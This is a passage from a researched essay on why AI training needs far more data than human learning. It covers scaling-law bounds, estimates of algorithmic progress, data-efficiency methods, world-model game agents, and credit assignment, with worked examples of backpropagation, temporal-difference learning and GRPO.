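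1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

Forty trillion tokens contain about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits of information. The child receives 15 times as much, so by this measure the AI system learns from less data.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in the comments that vision probably supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data, yet people born blind and deafblind people are basically as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer words than his figure of 200 million. Byrnes also points out that frontier models train on images, which should be counted in their data too.

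This is a strong reply to the claim that the quantity of sensory data makes people intelligent, since someone could lose almost all of that data and still learn a profession. It is a weaker reply to the claim that people need some physical experience to give words their meaning, since a deafblind child still handles objects, moves around and deals with other people. Byrnes also gives the 99% figure from memory and warns that how to calculate it is controversial. The LessWrong post's guess is that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, in which case a blind child still receives a lot.

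### Evolution

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years, and that a lifetime of experience only fine-tunes the result.

The genome is too small for this to be literally true. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, so even a genome that did nothing but describe them would have one bit for every 25,000 synapses. Patel notes that frontier models take up terabytes, so nothing like a trained model's weights could fit in the genome.

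Much else could fit in the genome, since a short program can specify how a network changes with experience, which regions connect to which, and what counts as a reward. Some psychologists believe that infants start with basic expectations about objects and other people. Patel favours neuroscientist Adam Marblestone's idea that the most important thing to evolve was what the brain tries to minimise or seek out as it learns. Results from game-playing AI offer some support. Several Atari games give points so rarely that ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress on them. Agent57, a system that also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the set. According to the LessWrong post, Byrnes doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and suspects an undiscovered form of reinforcement learning in which the brain plans with its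 own model of the world.

The human genome is too small to store as much knowledge as an LLM, so most of what a person knows must come from that person's own life. Whatever makes people efficient learners must also fit in the genome, which is less than a gigabyte and includes the instructions for the rest of the body, so somebody could in principle write it down. But its small size doesn't show how long it would take to find. Evolution found it over an enormous number of lifetimes, and according to the LessWrong post, AI developers will probably have to use computation to repeat at least part of that search.

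### Prior knowledge

An adult arrives at a new task knowing a lot. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they redrew the game to remove familiar cues but kept the layout, the rules and the shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

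| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Ladders and platforms hard to tell from empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects (the spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Each platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
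| All object cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

With everything hidden, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average may understate the difficulty if it leaves out those who quit.

The LessWrong post treats this experiment as central evidence that much of the human advantage comes from what people already know, and that most of the shocking comparisons compare an experienced adult with a network that starts with random weights. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, had never seen a map or a battle before it learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years' worth of human games and then 13,300 years of play against itself.

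But a large gap remained even when the experiment hid familiar cues. The full game was too hard for the learning algorithms of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a machine on a smaller one. People finished it with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when new textures hid the familiar cues. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million either way, so hiding the cues reduced the ratio from about 1,300 to about 600. If hiding every cue had slowed people elevenfold in the small game, as it did in the large one, the ratio would still have been around 120. Prior knowledge probably explains some of that remaining gap too, because the players still knew that arrow keys move a character and that things fall down. The agent is also old, and some later agents match average human scores on many Atari games after about two hours of play.

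A commenter on the LessWrong post cited a system whose designers had built in human-like assumptions about objects, physics and goals by hand. It then learned similar games almost as quickly as people do. Another commenter objected that the system did not use deep learning, so it is weak evidence of what deep learning could do. Both points seem right. Good assumptions can make an ordinary learner fast, but the result does not show how a neural network could acquire them without first training on a huge amount of data.

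### Model size

People may learn from little data simply because the brain is larger than any current model. Larger models need less data to reach the same performance. If each synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain has 15 to 20 times as many parameters as the largest models, though the sizes of those models are known only from rumour.

The usual way to test this is with a formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a paper best known for a model called Chinchilla. They trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the results to

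L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the model's number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

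Training takes computation roughly in proportion to N × D, so on a fixed budget a developer who doubles the model has to halve the data. At the best split, a small shift in either direction makes no difference to the loss, which requires that

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and the two add up to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now make the model infinitely large. Its size penalty disappears, so the data penalty alone can be as large as the two were together before the loss gets any worse. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that now suffices,

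B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b, and therefore D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, an infinitely large model cuts the data needed by a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the software used for the original fit had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Fits to other data give similar factors. Both exponents are about 0.353 in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which again gives 7.1, and a fit to newer text by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* gives 8.5. For computer code, the exponents in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) give about 5.

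Rounding the bound to 10, Patel concludes that scaling current models cannot close the gap and that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". Dividing the 200,000 tokens per human word by 8.5 still leaves about 24,000 tokens per word. A model only as large as the brain would save less, because with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents, a fifteenfold increase in size cuts the data needed by a factor of about 4.

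All of this depends on the formula holding far beyond the models used to fit it. Those models had up to about 16 billion parameters and were trained on at least 5 billion tokens. A brain would have about 100 trillion parameters and 200 million words, which is thousands of times more parameters than the largest of those models and about one twenty-fifth of the smallest amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and found that it became less accurate when predicting runs with up to 50 times more computation.

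Correcting most of the formula's known errors makes the size explanation look weaker. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the five models with the least data per parameter had higher losses than the formula predicted. *Predictable Scale* (2025) also reports that the formula underestimates loss when data are scarce. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), even with unlimited computation, models trained on a fixed stock of text get worse beyond a certain size because they start to overfit, learning accidents of the training text that don't hold elsewhere. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better formula, in which the size and data penalties interact because their sum is raised to a power. That power drops out of the derivation above, so the same expression for the bound applies with newly fitted exponents.

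One of the bound's two loopholes is that it assumes a model with the best balance of size and data, and some models are much smaller than that. For a model trained on ten times the optimal data for its size, the same formula with Besiroglu and colleagues' exponents allows a roughly 29-fold saving in data. Self-driving cars are the clearest example of undersized models. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for perhaps 32 billion parameters, which is thousands of times fewer than the brain's synapses. The LessWrong post plausibly argues that small model size is a large part of why self-driving systems need so many miles.

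The other loophole is that the formula describes one way of training networks. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, suggests that brains are enormously oversized networks that learn in very large steps from small, varied sets of experience. A model trained this way might follow a quite different curve, but this would be a new method, which is roughly what Patel says is missing. With current methods, size alone probably explains a single-digit factor of the data gap for language models.

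### The next skill

The LessWrong post concludes that most of the gap disappears once unfair comparisons are removed. Known ideas should close most of the rest, including larger models, replaying old experience, and practice inside a learned simulation of the world, though nearly all of them require extra computation. Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard both think that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but they draw opposite conclusions about timing and risk. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card. Bouchard infers that AGI is far away because nobody knows what is missing.

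Byrnes grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with Waymo's entire training. He proposes a fairer test, in which a general learning algorithm spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then gets 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

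The post's author replied that there was about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person. It would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard hardware and roughly two years of varied real driving, far more than 30 hours. The author also agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, so the two disagree less than the post's title suggests.

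They also disagree about whether imagined practice should count as data. A system that plays a hundred real games and millions more inside its own simulation looks efficient if only the real games count. Byrnes would count them all. He argues that a person who replays a chess game mentally is not attending to anything else, so in people such practice replaces new experience rather than adding to it. The choice hardly matters to an employer, because simulated practice needs only computation, but Byrnes's count seems better for judging whether machines learn the way brains do.

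Patel makes another argument that the points about evolution and upbringing don't answer. If trillions of tokens of pretraining only bring a model level with an educated adult, the model should then need about as much teaching and practice as the adult to learn the next skill. But a pretrained model still needs hundreds of experts and a great many rollouts for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

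The best answer in the LessWrong post is that pretrained models often learn new things quickly. They can pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming library after reading its documentation once. But this is in-context learning, and Patel is describing what it takes to train a skill into the weights.

Patel's comparison also overstates the difference somewhat. The companies want a model that handles every customer's version of a task at an expert's level, which is more than one new employee has to do, and a model needs only one task from outside to make a thousand attempts at it. The hundred professors in Patel's example were an illustration, not a measurement, so they don't support one commenter's conclusion that models need 100 times as much data as people for each additional skill. Frank's results are consistent with Patel's argument, since the children needed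 less and less data to learn each new word and the models did not. However, his models were small and trained from scratch, so the results cannot show how much data a large model already trained on most of the internet needs to learn a new skill.

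## How fast has the sample efficiency of AI training improved?

The gap in sample efficiency between AI and people would matter less to forecasts if AI training were quickly becoming more sample-efficient. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubted that sample efficiency had improved much in recent years and thought developers had mostly broadened and improved the training data. The best-known estimate of progress in training methods is that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Both could be right, because that estimate concerns compute efficiency rather than sample efficiency. For example, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, need roughly half the computation but just as much text.

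### What the eight-month figure measures

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, arrived at the figure by comparing 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they had the publication date, the size, the amount of training text and the score at predicting standard collections of Wikipedia articles and news. They started from the Chinchilla formula, in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters N and its training tokens D. Then they treated better methods as if they multiplied both. For data,

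effective D = D × e^(g × years)

and N has a growth rate of its own. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two rates gives the rate at which better methods save computation. The computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Between 2014 and 2023 that would add up to a 22,000-fold saving.

The fitted formula also implies a rate of improvement for data alone. The logarithm of its data penalty falls by 0.036 a year and the penalty's exponent is 0.040, so g is 0.036/0.040, or 0.9 a year. At that rate, effective data doubles about every nine months. The same calculation for model size gives a doubling time of nearly 12 years. If these estimates are right, almost all of the saving in computation came from needing less data.

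The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the 0.036 estimate runs from −0.002 to 0.080, which includes no progress. When Ho and colleagues refitted the formula to resampled data, higher estimates for data came with lower estimates for model size, and only the total was reasonably stable. They also acknowledge that their method can't show whether models got better at using text or developers found better text.

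Even the total is uncertain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates, including his own, and found that they ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error margins. Ho takes especially seriously the objection that his method assumes all developers have equally good software at any one time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

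### Where the savings came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Combined, the components and the switch to transformers from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary) saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so testing components one at a time overstates their combined effect. Adding other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76, which is still about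 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

Scale seems to explain most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and found that the avoidable part of the loss falls with computation C as

transformer: C^−0.093  LSTM: C^−0.067

The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the budget. It was about 8-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one, and it reaches 352-fold when extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023. Chinchilla rebalancing, the 2022 change to smaller models trained on more text, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all the other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total of about 3,360-fold (an earlier version of the paper gave 6,930). The transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

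The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at small scale. The finding that most of the gains come from two changes is more reliable than the total, because it held in all of these checks.

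Gains in compute efficiency don't measure sample efficiency. The second-largest gain, Chinchilla rebalancing, made models need more data. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer following the advice from before 2022 would use 1.3 × 10²² operations to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens of text. A developer following the newer advice would reach the same loss with 3.7 times less computation, but would need about 180 billion tokens, roughly four times as many.

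The measured rate also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Suppose developers invent nothing new and only train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their methods would seem to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with the training budget, but would show no improvement compared with ordinary transformers. Some of the progress in the eight-month figure may therefore come from larger budgets.

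### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the main improvement was in the training text. Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, though the two have almost the same architecture. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to a larger data set aimed at the skills people test. He admits that he has no detailed evidence and proposes testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data.

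Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a version of this experiment. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At their largest budget, the newest data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51-fold a year), and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24-fold a year). The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other.

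The data counts as "better" here partly because it resembles the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, program code and legal opinions, did worse than the smaller and older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English prose. Careful selection may also help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to cope with mediocre text. Patel and Han point out that many improvements to training recipes matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, which an experiment on small models cannot show.

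A rough cost comparison gives a similar picture. Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software tuned to that hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess by someone who disclaims expertise. The post also estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing, core learning algorithms have improved less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

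Progress through data still counts toward replacing workers. A company can find out which valuable skills its models lack, pay for examples and practice environments that teach those skills, and add this material to the next training run. Repeating this often enough could automate many jobs without any improvement in how the models learn. Millidge is more pessimistic. He thinks the need for so much hand-made data shows that models still lack the core of learning, and that covering every skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive.

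Better data also doesn't help with everything a worker has to learn. A model can learn a given skill from fewer tokens if somebody has already selected the useful ones. Nobody has done that for a particular firm's practices and customers, so the model's own sample efficiency matters more for learning those.

### Learning more from the same text

To measure improvements in sample efficiency, researchers have to hold the training data fixed. In one early comparison, Karpathy retrained a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits with 2022 techniques. Ho and colleagues report that this cut its error rate by 60%, a useful gain but a small one for 33 years of research.

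Since 2023 the BabyLM challenge has done something similar for language. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by early adolescence, or on 10 million in a harder track. The best entries in the first year beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests, which focus heavily on grammar. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher. The next year they limited training to ten passes over the text.

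Other researchers deliberately allow unlimited computation. They report *data efficiency*, the amount of text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new method used. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) uses this formula for ordinary training, with D in billions of tokens:

lowest achievable loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

With 200 million tokens, ordinary training can't get below a loss of about 3.77, however much computation it uses. Ordinary training would need slightly over a billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.18, so a method that reaches it with 200 million has a data efficiency of about 5.

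Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, achieved roughly that. Training on the same text many times normally makes a model overfit. They prevented this by penalizing large weights about 30 times more strongly than usual, which also let them use much larger models. Then they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Running many models takes a lot of compute, so they also trained one small model to imitate eight, which kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

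Q Labs, a research company, started a public contest to train models on 100 million tokens with no limit on computation. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported 10-fold data efficiency in March, within a few weeks of the start. In June, *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reached 12.9-fold. Its method saves a copy of the model after every two passes over the text, and raises and lowers the learning rate in between so that the copies differ. Each new copy learns from the predictions of the one before. A final step works out how much weight to give each copy's predictions.

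| Method | Text used | Data efficiency | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong penalty, larger models and averaging (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.17 | Unlimited computation; the figure is an extrapolation |
| Averaging, for further training in mathematics (Kim and colleagues) | 4 billion tokens | 17.5 | Several models and repeated passes |
| Averaging large models (Q Labs) | 100 million tokens | 10 | 18 billion parameters in total |
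| Many linked copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 | 960 passes with a model of 1.8 billion parameters |

These gains require much more computation. Reading 100 million tokens 960 times takes about 74 times as much computation as reading 1.29 billion tokens once with a model of the same size. The returns also diminish, as going from 256 passes to 960 raised data efficiency only from about 12 times to 12.9 times. Qin and colleagues likewise found that computation substitutes less well for data as models and data sets grow, though Kim and colleagues expect their own saving to persist with more text.

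A model trained on roughly as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime can now match one trained in the ordinary way on 1.3 billion tokens. Most of this progress in sample efficiency is recent. But 1.3 billion tokens is about 1/230 of the 300 billion that GPT-3 was trained on, which were drawn from a collection of about 500 billion.

Another approach is to generate more text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (2025), a model learns how related documents in a collection differ, then writes new documents that follow the same pattern. Its developers reported that this achieved up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times more original text would have brought. Each comparison used the same amount of training, but writing the new documents took extra computation. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* found that combining generated text into very long documents worked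 better than rephrasing each original.

A stranger idea is to train the model first on patterns that aren't language, such as cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change step by step according to the same rule. Predicting these grids might teach the model to work out hidden rules before it reads any text. The researchers who first tried this reported that it improved perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by 5.7% in their largest experiment.

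In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues reproduced most of that gain, then eliminated it by choosing better starting weights. Adding automata training to the normal training still helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When automata training used part of a fixed compute budget, it never beat spending the whole budget on ordinary text, even when the text had to be repeated. Models also lost what they had learned from the automata once they started training on language. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found that the token savings from this kind of preliminary training often changed between runs and varied with the model and the language.

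The most recent result is somewhat more encouraging. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (November 2026) reports that feeding a network's internal results back into it reduces both the computation and the original text needed. This held at every budget tested once the model had more than about 75 different tokens of text per parameter. Today's models have far more than that. A learner with as many connections as a brain and as many words as a person encounters would have far fewer than one token per parameter, so this method improves current training without making it much more like human learning.

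### Atari and imagined practice

AI systems now need far less experience to learn games. The 2015 version of DeepMind's DQN learned dozens of Atari games from the screen and the score. It reached roughly human scores on many of them after 200 million frames of each game, about 38 days of continuous play. In 2021, EfficientZero came close to DQN's overall performance with about two hours of play per game. That is 500 times less, which means the experience needed halved about every nine months.

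Florian Dorner's 2021 study, which Ho and colleagues summarise, found similar rates on Atari and simulated robots, with sample efficiency doubling every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the score required. Since then, researchers have mostly kept the two-hour limit and tried to raise scores. EfficientZero V2 (2024) did this and also extended the method to controlling simulated robots.

EfficientZero needs less experience because it learns a world model. It trains a network on its own play to predict what each action will lead to and how many points it will bring. Before each real move, it uses this network to try out about 50 imagined moves and picks the move with the best prospects. It then trains itself to choose such moves directly. Over the 100,000 real moves that fit in the two-hour limit, it makes about 5 million imagined ones. It also goes back over old games with its improved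 network, so it can learn more from the same experience.

Dreamer 4 (2025), from Google DeepMind, learned a world model of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised only inside that model. When tested in the real game, it sometimes mined a diamond, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It succeeded in under 1% of attempts, but it used about 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI system that had learned from videos of people playing.

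Critics object that this approach reduces the need for real experience only by adding computation for every imagined move, and Byrnes would count those moves as experience too. Building the world model also takes data. Two hours of play is enough to learn how an Atari game works, but Minecraft took 2,500 hours of other people's play, and a model of how customers react to a price rise would probably need data from a great many customers. If the world model is wrong, the learner may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. The sample-efficiency gains in games are therefore most relevant to jobs where somebody can simulate the work accurately, as with much of programming.

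### How long would a 1,000-fold gap take to close?

If sample efficiency improved by the same factor every year, the formula already applied to Cotra's model would give the time to close a 1,000-fold gap:

years = 3 / log₁₀(yearly factor)

The table applies this to the rates above and to one from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which pooled four estimates of progress in efficiency. Most of these rates do not measure sample efficiency, so using them assumes that sample efficiency improves as fast as what they do measure.

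| Source of the rate | What improved | Yearly factor | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Training computation, including later stages of training | 10 (2 to 50) | 3 (1.8 to 10) |
| Dorner | Experience needed in games and simulated control | 1.6 to 5.3 | 4 to 15 |
| Ho and colleagues, total | Training computation | 2.7 | 7 |
| DQN to EfficientZero | Experience needed in Atari games | 2.5 | 7.4 |
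| Tadepalli | Mostly the computation needed to run a model | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 7.5 (3.4 to 16) |
| Ho and colleagues, data term | Text needed, through better methods or better text | 2.5 | 7.7 (3.5 to never) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training computation | 2.1 | 9 |
| Patel and Han, data | Training computation, through better text | 1.5 | 17 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithms | 1.3 | 26 |
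| Patel and Han, recipes | Training computation, through better recipes | 1.24 | 32 |

Several rows give seven or eight years, but they measure different things, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The error range for the one that concerns text also includes the possibility of no progress. The rows that come closest to isolating the learning algorithm in language models give 26 and 32 years.

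Those slow rates may understate what researchers could do if they tried. Until recently, developers of language models had plenty of text but too little computation, so they had little reason to save data. In Atari games, where a fixed limit on experience became a popular test, researchers cut the experience needed 500-fold in under seven years. Q Labs' 10-fold gain within weeks of starting also suggests that nobody had looked very hard for such improvements. If the later 12.9-fold gain carried over to the largest models, the remaining gap would be about 78-fold. Closing it would take 17 years at 1.3-fold a year, or under five at 2.5-fold. But the 12.9-fold gain came from using much more computation, so developers may not be able to repeat it.

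These time estimates depend more on the rate of improvement than on the size of the gap. A gap ten times larger would add only a third to each estimate, whereas the choice of rate changes it about tenfold. If AI doubled the pace of research, all of the estimates would halve.

The formula also assumes steady progress, which the history of compute efficiency gives little reason to expect. If most of a decade's gains came from two changes, a 1,000-fold gap could barely narrow for years and then shrink a great deal with one new method. The yearly rate would then be mostly a guess about when somebody will find that method.

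## What is the credit assignment problem, and how far has it been solved?

Sample efficiency depends partly on credit assignment, which for a neural network is two problems. The structural problem is working out which weights to change after a mistake, and by how much. The temporal problem is working out which of the system's earlier actions led to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the temporal problem to Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each success involves a vast number of internal decisions. Researchers have a good working answer to the structural problem and have partly solved the temporal one, mostly for tasks that a computer can check and repeat.

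### Which parameters to change

One way to measure a weight's effect on the error is to change the weight slightly, run the network again and see how much the error changes. Doing this for every weight in a network with a trillion weights would take a trillion runs for a single example. *Backpropagation* calculates the effects of all the weights in one forward pass and one backward pass. It can do this because a weight affects the error through a chain of simple steps, and multiplying the effects of the steps gives the effect of the whole chain.

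Take a network with only two weights. It multiplies its input, 2, by a first weight of 0.5, which gives 1. Then it multiplies that by a second weight of 3, which gives an output of 3. The right output was 5, and the error is the squared difference, which is 4. Working backwards from the error:

effect of the output = 2 × (3 − 5) = −4

effect of the second weight = −4 × 1 = −4

effect of the middle value = −4 × 3 = −12

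effect of the first weight = −12 × 2 = −24

Raising the first weight by 0.01 therefore lowers the error by about 0.24, while raising the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.04. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the simplest version moves weights with larger effects further. In a real network, many paths lead from a weight to the error, so backpropagation adds up the effects along all of them.

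Backpropagation calculates exactly how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error on the current examples. It doesn't find the change that would help most with future examples, or the one that would leave older skills intact. It also works only if every step between a weight and the error is known. When an agent emails a customer, no error signal can pass back through the customer's decision about how to reply, because the customer is not part of the network. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that web pages, tools and running code interrupt the calculation in the same way. Where this happens, training has to rely on comparing what the agent did with what happened afterwards.

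### Which actions mattered

Suppose a salesperson lowers a price in March and signs a record contract in September. Any of the hundreds of emails and calls in between might have helped. Or the customer may simply have had money left in the budget, a rival may have closed a factory, or a colleague may have persuaded the customer. Pignatelli and colleagues write that as tasks come closer to real-world complexity, each action accounts for a smaller part of the outcome. Judging actions by their results can also mislead, because an action that turned out badly may have been the best choice given what the agent knew. According to Zhang, most current methods don't distinguish bad decisions from bad outcomes.

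Collecting more records does not always help, as Zhang proves with an abstract example. In business terms, suppose half of a company's customers are annoyed and it gives a discount only to them. Everyone renews, and the company's records don't show who was annoyed. The annoyed half might have left without the discount. Or they might have stayed anyway, while the contented half would have found a discount suspicious and left. Giving everyone a discount, rather than no one, would raise the renewal rate by 50 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 50 in the second, yet the company's records would be the same in both cases.

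No algorithm can use those records alone to tell the two cases apart. Somebody has to vary the discounts and compare the results, or already know something about customers. People face the same limit, so their skill at learning from experience can't come only from processing outcomes better. It probably depends a good deal on what they already know about causes.

### Temporal-difference learning and policy gradients

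In *temporal-difference learning*, the learner predicts the outcome at every step and learns from changes in its own prediction. It keeps a *value function*, V, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. When it moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

α sets how quickly the learner updates its estimates, and γ can make distant rewards count for less. Suppose the salesperson puts the chance of a contract at 0.4, telephones the customer, and then raises it to 0.7 because the customer asked for a draft. No reward has arrived yet, but with γ at 1 the bracket equals +0.3. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the situation before the call rises from 0.40 to 0.43. The +0.3 also measures the call's credit, and it is available months before the contract. Over many attempts, the estimates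 for earlier situations rise too, as information about the outcome spreads back to the first steps.

The weakness is that the learner uses one guess to correct another. If it wrongly rates a request for a draft as a good sign, it will credit whatever produces such requests.

*Policy gradient* methods change behaviour directly. A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, and for a language model the actions are tokens. After each attempt, training adjusts the weights according to

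change in weights ∝ (reward − baseline) × gradient of the action's log probability

Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to make the action more likely. The baseline is roughly the expected reward, and the difference between the reward and the baseline is the *advantage*. If an attempt went better than expected, its actions become more likely. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses the reward of the whole attempt for every action in it. PPO, which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, adds a learned value function that gives each token its own advantage, and limits how much one update can change the policy.

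*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for dropping the value function. The value function is usually a second model about as large as the one being trained, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

### One GRPO update

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, uses the average reward of a group of rollouts of the same task as the baseline:

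advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. Two rollouts reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433, so

each success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73

each failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Some software divides by seven instead of eight when it calculates the standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, the group size and the variety of rewards among the factors that affect how informative the estimate is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks where nearly every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. If only one of the eight rollouts had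 succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65 when dividing by eight.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a successful rollout followed a dead end for 3,000 tokens before recovering, training makes the dead end more likely along with the step that solved the problem. If a failed rollout was correct until a mistake in its last line, training makes the correct reasoning less likely too.

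GRPO works anyway, because useful steps appear more often in successes. A good idea that appears in both successes and one failure gets a total of about +2.9, while a habit that appears in all eight rollouts gets zero. But a useless habit that appears in one success and one failure gets about +1.2, and only more rollouts will cancel out such accidents. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. Its model improved from 82.9% to 88.2% on a test of school mathematics and from 46.8% to 51.7% on a harder one. It also improved on a Chinese test whose questions were not in the RL training data.

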